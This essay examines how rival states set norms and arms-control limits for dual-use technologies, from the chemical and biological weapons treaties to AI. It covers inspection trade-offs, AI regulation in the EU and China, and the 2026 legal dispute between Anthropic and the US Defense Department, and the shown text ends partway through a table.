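# International norms for powerful dual-use technologies: rivalry between states, legitimate use and abuse, and the case of AI

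## What do "dual use" and "international norm" mean?

A dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear fission, for example, can generate electricity or destroy cities. Since 1945 governments have tried to keep the benefits of such technologies while limiting the dangers, first with nuclear energy, from the late 1960s with biology, and more recently with computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these attempts are treaties with inspectors, while others are little more than a shared understanding that a respectable government does not do certain things. The governments that most need such rules are usually rivals. Each would like to restrain the other while staying free itself, and there is no world police force to enforce the rules.

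### Two senses of dual use

European Union export law defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military purposes, according to *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. American export rules take a similar approach. Biologists often mean something else by the term. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, contrasts the export rules with a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. That report defined the dilemma in terms of technologies that people can use legitimately for human betterment or misuse for bioterrorism, with no reference to military use.

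The benefit-and-harm sense is newer. A letter in *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology, dates it to 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus with 100% lethality. Such a virus is a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control it after release, but that might not deter a cult that wanted to kill people at random. The definition also affects the remedy. Export licences suit cases where the worry is a foreign army buying equipment, but National Academies reports in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls as a way to govern risky research in the life sciences.

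The two senses of "dual use" differ because some military uses are legitimate and some abuses involve civilian programmes or groups. Several navies run submarines on nuclear reactors, which the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, although it does forbid most of its members to build nuclear bombs. A government can also abuse a civilian nuclear power programme by using it to acquire the material and skills for a weapon. A single chemical can have both civilian and military uses. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is occasionally used in cosmetics and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Armies lawfully buy chemicals for fuel, explosives and medicine, while a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

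AI shows the same pattern. An army may lawfully use AI software to translate documents or plan its supply of spare parts. An interior ministry that uses face recognition to track its critics is abusing the technology without any military purpose. European law has begun to address this second kind of case. The 2021 export regulation keeps the civil and military definition of dual use, but it also controls cyber-surveillance items because buyers might misuse them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, as Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* reports.

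Some scholars think the term "dual use" does more harm than good. *The Limits of Dual Use* (Mahfoud, Aicardi, Datta and colleagues, 2018) argues that dividing uses into two kinds hides which ones are objectionable, and that regulators should name specific harmful uses instead. One letter in reply defends the term, provided that people distinguish its older, strategic sense from its newer, moral one. Another argues that changing a term with such a long history in chemical and biological arms control would only cause confusion. The critics seem right that calling a technology dual use describes what it could do but leaves open whether any particular use is legitimate or an abuse.

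That judgement is even harder when it depends on intent. In Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets designed to spread biological agents. The United States maintained that the aim was to protect Americans against attack. Building identical bomblets for an offensive purpose might have broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Norms, treaties and arms control

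*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. An international norm, in the sense of a norm between states, is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not a treaty states it. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in how states justify their actions. For example, the United States continued to use land mines in South Korea but felt compelled to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines.

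They deliberately separate the existence of a norm from obedience to it, so that whether norms change what states do remains an open question. As a result, there can be strong evidence that a norm exists but weak evidence that it has any effect. In the Korean case, American officials recognised the norm, but this did not make them remove the mines. Norms also vary in strength and reach, and some hold in only one region. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it, since slavery once rested on a widespread belief that it was appropriate.

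A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges its members to give up chemical weapons. A norm can exist before states write it into a treaty, and it can put pressure on governments that never signed. An institution, in the sociological sense that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, is a set of related rules and practices. Sovereignty is an example, since it consists of many norms about borders, recognition and interference. Diplomats also commonly use the word "institution" for organisations with staff and a budget, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

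Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire category of ground-launched missiles. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, point out that arms control does not require a formal treaty, inspections or a means of enforcement, though many people came to expect all three. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow announced matching restraints without negotiating a treaty. Arms control also differs from disarmament. Disarmers want fewer weapons because they regard weapons as a main cause of war, whereas an arms control agreement could allow more of some weapon if that made a crisis less likely to end in war. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the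 political scientist Morton Halperin gave the field its best-known statement of purpose, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of competing, and limiting the violence if war comes.

Non-proliferation instead targets the states and groups that do not yet have a weapon. For example, some forty governments coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group so that their companies do not supply materials to countries that might make chemical weapons.

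A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military Confidence-Building Measures* lists hotlines between heads of state and advance notice of missile tests. It also lists restrictions on troops and weapons, which overlap with arms control.

### The security dilemma

Unlike rules inside a state, rules between states have no higher authority to enforce them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government, not necessarily disorder. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) works out its consequences in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article the field still uses as a starting point. He begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller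 meal and the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but each hunter will stay only if he expects the others to stay, so a hunter who voices doubts gives the others a reason to leave first.

Jervis compares this game with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to cheat is stronger because a player does better by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating too. A state deciding whether to build a weapon or hold back would rank the outcomes in the two games as follows, with 1 as the best.

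| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 1 | 2 |
| We build, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both states build | 3 | 3 |
| We hold back, the rival builds | 4 | 4 |

In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while the other builds. Fear of this outcome can start an arms race between two states that would both be better off without one. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only rational move is to build. If the two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, restraint becomes possible, because each could lose future cooperation by building.

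Real states face difficulties that the hunters do not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour that is content today may not be content in ten years. States also alarm others when they seek territory and resources abroad to feel safe at home. Finally, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is known as the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows protect the household without threatening the neighbours, but few military defences are so harmless. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. British ministers saw that a German fleet threatened them but, Jervis argues, often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed.

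The same habit of mind can stop people from considering restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the cases in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, or both did, but he never considered the case in which neither did. He favoured building because, even if both built and Britain spent a good deal of money for no advantage, that was still much better than letting Russia build alone.

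Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends heavily on how badly a state would suffer if it did so and the other cheated. Jervis illustrates this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, and so could wait. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Both camps could accept the same logic and still disagree about the size of the loss. An agreement is therefore easier to reach when a cheat would gain little, when the victim would have time to recover, or when each side has good reason to expect the other to comply. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It helps with several of these conditions, since a state that discovers a breach early can still respond.

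Rival states can still agree to restraint. Around 1960, the founders of arms control theory rejected the older assumption that political tension had to ease first. According to Larsen and Wirtz, they argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could remain enemies and still agree on ways to avoid a nuclear war. But according to the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, arms control is the exception rather than the rule, because states need it most when they are competing intensely, which is also when they find it hardest to trust each other (CNAS 2022).

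### What AI adds

AI differs from earlier dual-use technologies in who makes it, how widely it applies, how easily it spreads and how fast it changes. State programmes built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most of the leading AI systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), attributes over 90% of notable models to industry. A government that signs an agreement on AI is therefore making promises about firms it does not run. Scharre and Lamberth, writing for CNAS in 2022, note that AI also has countless non-military applications, unlike landmines or missiles. A trained model is a set of files, so a second copy costs almost nothing, whereas a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Stanford HAI also finds that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, or about 36-fold over three years.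 That figure measures what goes into the models, not what they can do, but it gives an idea of how much can change while diplomats negotiate a text.

Rivals that want rules for such a technology have three problems to solve, and the first is where to draw the line between legitimate use and abuse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) includes clear lines among the conditions that favour arms control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the obvious clear line, a ban on all military use of AI, unworkable and suggests that states might forbid particular applications instead. The rules would then have to describe those applications precisely enough for governments, generals and software companies all to recognise them.

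States must also be able to detect when someone breaks a norm. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, however, describes verification as challenging but achievable by several possible methods. Verification depends heavily on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and on integration, which is how widely a technology is used across armies and economies. When a technology is highly integrated, inspections reveal more than inspectors need to know.

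A rival may respect the line because it fears retaliation, but retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. Harris and colleagues think deterrence has played a major part in preventing the use of nuclear weapons, but consider it much less effective against biological and cyber attacks, whose source is hard to identify. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* emphasizes reciprocity: a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to do the same and build the weapon themselves, so it complies to keep them complying. Finnemore and Sikkink would add fear of disapproval, and in their view calculation and a sense of what is proper usually work together. A government may also refrain from an act because it no longer thinks of it as an option.

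## How can a rule separate legitimate use from abuse?

A rule can separate legitimate use from abuse by at least five criteria: the purpose of an activity, what somebody holds or how much of it, conduct and its effects, who the user is, and how much control people keep over a machine. All five appear in legal texts, and many laws combine several.

| Line drawn by | Example | What an inspector or court must establish |
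|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Why a laboratory holds a germ or toxin |
| Object or quantity | Chemical Weapons Convention, limit of one tonne per country on the most dangerous listed chemicals | What a state holds, and how much |
| Conduct or effect | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 51 | What an attacker did and what harm he expected |
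| User | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IX | Whether the state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 |
| Human control | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people checked the machine's result before anyone acted on it |

### The purpose test

Purpose matters most in the chemical and biological treaties, which had to cover substances that industry and medicine could not give up. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (as published by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty) counts every toxic chemical and every precursor, an ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a purpose the treaty permits. Even then, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

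The permitted purposes fall into four groups. The first covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, and the second covers protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) sets out the other two, which are law enforcement and military purposes that do not rely on poisoning people. An army may therefore keep toxic rocket fuel, because it wants the fuel for its energy. Whether tear gas is allowed depends on the circumstances. Police may use it against a riot, but the treaty text that the Conference on Disarmament negotiated forbids states to use tear gas or any other riot control agent as a method of warfare.

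Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced by the National Academies Press, works in a similar way. Members promise never to make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins unless they can justify both the kind and the amount by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with a vaccine.) *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that this ban is not absolute, since a laboratory may hold an agent in an amount it can justify. The biological treaty permits less, however, because it has no separate exception for law enforcement or for other military purposes.

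Lawyers call this kind of rule a general purpose criterion. It bans a substance unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. Such a rule has the advantage of not going out of date. If a chemist invents a new nerve agent for use in war, the ban covers it at once, even before diplomats learn of it. The criterion also lets ordinary industry carry on. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but nobody could ban it outright because cities need it for clean water.

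A rule based on purpose is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot observe intentions. The words "types and quantities" partly make up for this, because an inspector can check what a state holds and how much. A state with several tonnes of ricin, a plant poison, cannot plausibly claim to need it all for research. But this evidence is weaker when a small amount is enough for either a peaceful purpose or a weapon. A team testing a vaccine and a team designing a weapon both need the live germ. Germs also multiply, so a laboratory with a small stock today could have a much larger one next month.

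### What an inspector could learn from an ink factory

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention places it in Schedule 2, a list of chemicals that pose a significant risk but also have some commercial uses. In an example with invented figures, a factory uses three tonnes a month to make ink. An inspector could infer the factory's purpose from its stock, output and customers.

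The inspector might begin with the storage tanks. Six tonnes would be two months' supply, a sensible reserve. Sixty tonnes would last twenty months, and the manager would have to explain why the firm had tied up so much money. The explanation could be innocent, such as a bulk discount or a large order that fell through, and the inspector could check it against invoices.

Checking the factory's output is a better test, because the thiodiglycol it uses should end up in the ink. If the ink is one-tenth thiodiglycol by weight, the 36 tonnes that the factory uses in a year should produce 360 tonnes of ink. If the firm's records show only 200 tonnes, that ink would contain 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, leaving 16 tonnes missing. The explanation could be poor bookkeeping, a secret buyer or, less plausibly for such a large amount, spillage.

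The inspector would also check who the customers are. Printing companies that own presses and order ink every month fit the stated purpose, but a trading company with no factory that buys pure thiodiglycol does not, or at least the inspector would need to know who buys from the trader. The inspector would also look for things an ink factory doesn't need, such as machinery for filling shells.

None of these clues proves intent by itself, but together they make a false story hard to maintain, because a cheat has to invent matching stocks, sales and buyers. Measurements are never exact, though, and a 1% error on 36 tonnes is 360 kilograms, which might not matter to an army but could matter a great deal to a terrorist group. A legitimate factory could also switch to making weapons after the inspector has left. How the chemical treaty's inspections work in practice and why the biological treaty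 has none are separate questions.

### Objects, effects, users and human control

Rules about objects or quantities avoid most of the work of establishing intent, because inspectors can count shells and weigh drums of chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes some of these rules alongside its purpose test. It bans munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and it limits each member to a total of one tonne of the chemicals in Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals.

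A list covers only what its drafters thought of, and many objects have more than one use. A sprayer that spreads pesticide over a field, for example, can also spread a germ. The Red Cross overview describes how the United States objected when another member of the Biological Weapons Convention claimed the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. The United States held that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no use other than for weapons, or that their makers had meant them for that use. The ICRC points out that few items would meet that standard.

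Numerical limits on AI have a related problem. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold is clear, but a dangerous model can fall below it if developers find a way to get the same abilities from less computing power.

A rule about conduct or effects applies to any technology. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The article covers attacks with a rifle or an AI targeting system equally, so nobody needs to decide whether either is "dual-use". But it does little to stop a state from building up the means to break it,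 and courts usually apply it after people have died. The word "excessive" also leaves much to the commander's judgement. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although it accepts many of the underlying rules.

The best-known rule about users is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Such a rule is easy to apply because everybody knows which states may have the weapons. But status is a poor guide to behaviour, and a permitted state can still do something terrible. The other states also have an obvious reason to resent the rule.

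Finally, a rule can require people to stay in control. When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which has yet to take effect, requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for police and border work where they consider it disproportionate. The check would catch some of the system's mistakes, but fewer if the two officers were tired and approved whatever appeared on the screen. Human control makes accidents less likely, but it would not prevent abuse if both officers wanted to arrest a government's critics. Diplomats have argued for longer about human control of weapons, and that debate has its own definitions and proposals.

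### AI that finds flaws in software

The purpose test works much less well for an AI system that finds vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its owner did not intend, such as read private files. A hospital's security team and a gang that plans to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom would both want the system to search the hospital's software for vulnerabilities and write a short program, called an exploit, to prove that each one is real.

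The type of use is therefore almost no guide to its purpose, and the amount of use may even be misleading. The hospital needs to find and repair every serious flaw, while the gang may need only one, so the hospital could well be the heavier user.

The clues from the ink factory also don't apply well to AI. Copying or running an AI model uses up no stock of material, so the accounts won't show a shortfall like the missing 16 tonnes. Its output is text, which a user can send anywhere. The best remaining evidence is what the user does next. A defender normally reports the flaw to the software's maker and installs a repair, whereas an attacker keeps it secret. Even this evidence is less clear for intelligence agencies, which may report some flaws and keep others for spying. If the first evidence of bad intent is the attack itself, it comes too late to protect the hospital.

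In 2026 leading developers resorted to choosing who could use their models. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company and later gave government partners access, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling in a case described below. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, had begun using Mythos.

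OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

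This is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, and a better test would be hard to devise at short notice. But somebody must decide who deserves trust, and for now that is mostly the company. A trusted user may also lose a password or employ a dishonest engineer. The arrangement works only while the developer controls access. If another firm releases a comparable open-weight model, anyone can download and run it without approval.

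A user test is harder to agree on between rival states, because some trusted users have the job of attacking computer networks. The California court found that even before Mythos, Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department permitted offensive cyber operations. An American official may see such operations as legitimate national defence, but a Chinese official whose ministry is the target will not. A user test could become an international norm only if both governments accepted the same list of users, or at least the same limits on what those users may do.

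### Where states disagree about abuse

In the thiodiglycol case, nobody defends the use of mustard gas, and the difficulty is finding out who intends to use it. Legitimate use is harder to separate from abuse in surveillance, control of information and military targeting, because governments disagree about which uses are wrong even when they know all the facts.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has the most specific list of forbidden uses. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, predicting solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, and building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as a missing person or an imminent terrorist attack. These bans apply different tests,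 since the ban on social scoring depends largely on effect, while the limits on live face recognition depend on the user, the place and the purpose.

But Article 2 of the same act excludes any AI system that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that searches a crowd for a face must follow Article 5, but an intelligence agency that does so solely for national security does not have to. If the police later use the agency's system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies.

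Defenders of the exclusion point out that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and that the AI Act's preamble describes international law as a more suitable framework for lethal force. They also argue that intelligence agencies cannot easily explain their methods to a market regulator. But citizens are least able to watch the state's most powerful and secretive bodies, so the exclusion removes the Act's protection where abuse would be hardest to discover. European human rights law still applies, but it has no comparable list of forbidden AI systems.

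The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention does not cover national defence. Under Article 3, members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The EU act's exclusion for national security has no such condition. However, the condition mostly restates duties that governments already have, and each government is the first judge of its own security interests.

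China draws the line in a different place. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 emphasises sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This view treats abuse mainly as something that crosses a border. At home, Article 26 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires that cameras and identification equipment in public places serve public security, and generally forbids other uses of the images. On paper this is a purpose test, much like those in the weapons treaties, but the government itself decides whether the purpose is genuine, with no foreign inspector to check. A government that treats peaceful dissent as a threat to public security can justify a great deal of surveillance under this test.

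The contrast is sharpest for information. China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A Chinese regulator would call this protecting social order. Many Europeans would call it censorship, and an American court would probably strike down such a rule as a breach of free speech. China and Western governments could still agree to condemn a narrower act, such as faking another government's emergency broadcast, because they would not first have to agree on how to treat their own citizens.

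Neither European text covers military targeting, so the main limits on it come from the laws of war. China's 2021 position paper on military AI urges states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That principle concerns the balance of power between states and does not settle whether an officer may strike a house that an AI system has marked as a command post. The answer depends on the evidence, the people inside and the harm he expects. Western governments may accept the same rule about civilian harm and still disagree, with China or with each other, about a particular strike.

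### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The American company Anthropic and its own government also disagreed over surveillance and weapons in 2026. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people by itself.

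According to the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the new wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods essential to national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

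Even the extent of the ban is in dispute. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's account of the undisputed facts mentions only the two uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either. The argument was therefore largely about who may set the limit.

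The department's best argument is about democratic responsibility, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even without meaning any harm. A commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will work. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested officers could phone the company for an exception, which would be impractical during a battle.

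Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law dated from before AI made it possible to gather and combine so much information about people. On this view, limiting use to what is lawful is too weak where the law does not yet account for AI. The company also offered to help the department move to another supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the appeals court that punishing a company for its safeguards would discourage other companies from having them.

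The claim that Anthropic might secretly disable Claude during an operation is the weakest part of the government's case. The California court found no evidence that the company could change or even see a model once the department had installed it, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped the claim. The concern about control is stronger, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training. Anthropic's two arguments also have limits. Its doubts about reliability would justify a restriction only until the technology improves, and Congress could close the gap in surveillance law. But until Congress does, a company that merely declines to sell a service is not obviously taking over the government's role.

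The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two statutes with different tests. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that the company did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

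On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under that law the risk may come from "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

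Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American firm that openly builds safety limits into its product.

As of 20 November 2026, the department may still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Judge Lin's order blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither case requires a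 court to decide whether AI-driven mass surveillance or autonomous warfare is itself legitimate.

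## Which dual-use technologies can rivals agree to limit?

Rivals find it easiest to limit a technology when outsiders can tell its military form from its civilian one, and when inspecting it reveals few other secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to limit missiles in underground silos, which met both conditions. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, which met neither condition, failed. The theory that explains this difference also predicts that rivals will be unable to control military AI, but the evidence for that prediction is much weaker.

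### Why states refuse inspectors

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both agreed to build fewer weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in. That fear is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare, but it doesn't explain why states so often keep inspectors out.

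Inspectors can learn more than whether a state is cheating. A team that searches a base for banned missiles also sees how soldiers guard the base and what other weapons are there, which would help anyone planning to attack it. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

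Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, typically in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for any deal on air or ground forces. Britain resisted them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop trusting the guarantee if they saw the stocks.

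The same trade-off may have contributed to the 2003 Iraq war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear that inspections would endanger the regime. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their conclusion about the war seems too confident, because by their own account the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, so proof that he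 had disarmed might not have satisfied it.

### A game with inspectors

A game with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. Two states consider a deal to stop building a weapon. Each can expect one of four results, scored so that higher numbers are better.

| What happens to a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody notices | 4 |
| Both states keep the agreement | 3 |
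| Both states race | 2 |
| It cheats and inspectors catch it | 1 |

Inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*. A state that is caught does worse than in an open race, because it has paid for a secret programme and its rival is now alert. Inspections also harm each state by an amount *c*, mainly by revealing its secrets to the other side.

Inspections reduce a state's payoff by *c* whether or not it cheats, so a state that keeps the agreement receives 3 − *c*. Before subtracting *c*, a state that cheats receives 1 with probability *p* and 4 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average payoff after inspections is 4 − 3*p* − *c*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 is at least 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must be at least 1/3. Each state must also do at least as well under the agreement as in a race, where it receives 2, so *c* can be at most 1.

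A one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains one point if undetected and loses two if caught. If undetected cheating were worth 7 points instead of 4, perhaps because the weapon could win a war outright, the chance of getting caught, *p*, would have to be at least 2/3.

Either condition may be easy to meet alone, but meeting both is harder because better inspections usually expose more secrets, so *c* rises with *p*. If *c* is twice *p*, inspections that catch a third of all cheats give a *c* of 2/3, and the deal works. If the technology sits among more sensitive secrets and *c* is four times *p*, the same inspections give a *c* of 4/3, which is more than either state will accept. The most they would accept is a *p* of 1/4, and at that level each state does better by cheating.

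Satellites can make the second deal acceptable to both governments. If they catch 20% of cheats without anybody's permission, inspectors need to catch only one in six of the rest to bring the total to a third. Each state loses four times the inspectors' detection rate, so its loss is now 2/3, which is low enough for both to sign. If satellites alone caught a third of cheats, the states would not need inspectors.

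*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* uses a more elaborate model, in which one state may arm while another monitors it over many rounds, and the deal ends if the monitoring state detects cheating. The main drawback of inspection is the military advantage it gives the monitoring state, since inspectors' salaries are negligible. Monitoring never has to be perfect, and if it exposed no secrets unrelated to cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. That result assumes that both governments know what the other stands to gain and lose, which was not true of Washington and Baghdad.

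Negotiators can also look for inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. One Soviet plant made both a missile that the planned INF Treaty would ban and a similar-looking one that it would allow. American engineers devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. The sensor lowered *c* in the game while keeping *p* high enough.

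A neutral inspectorate that reported only "complying" or "cheating" would achieve something similar if both sides trusted it. But the CIA used the inspections in Iraq for spying, so a government might reasonably doubt that the inspectorate would be free of spies.

### What makes a technology hard to limit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to distinguishability and integration, which they judge by six attributes. A deal needs more inspection when military use is harder to tell from civilian use, and each inspection reveals more when armies and industries use the technology more widely.

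| Dimension | Attribute | Helps a deal | Hinders a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical form | Large, or unlike the civilian version | Small, or identical to it |
| Distinguishability | Development | Separate designs and production methods | Shared equipment and methods |
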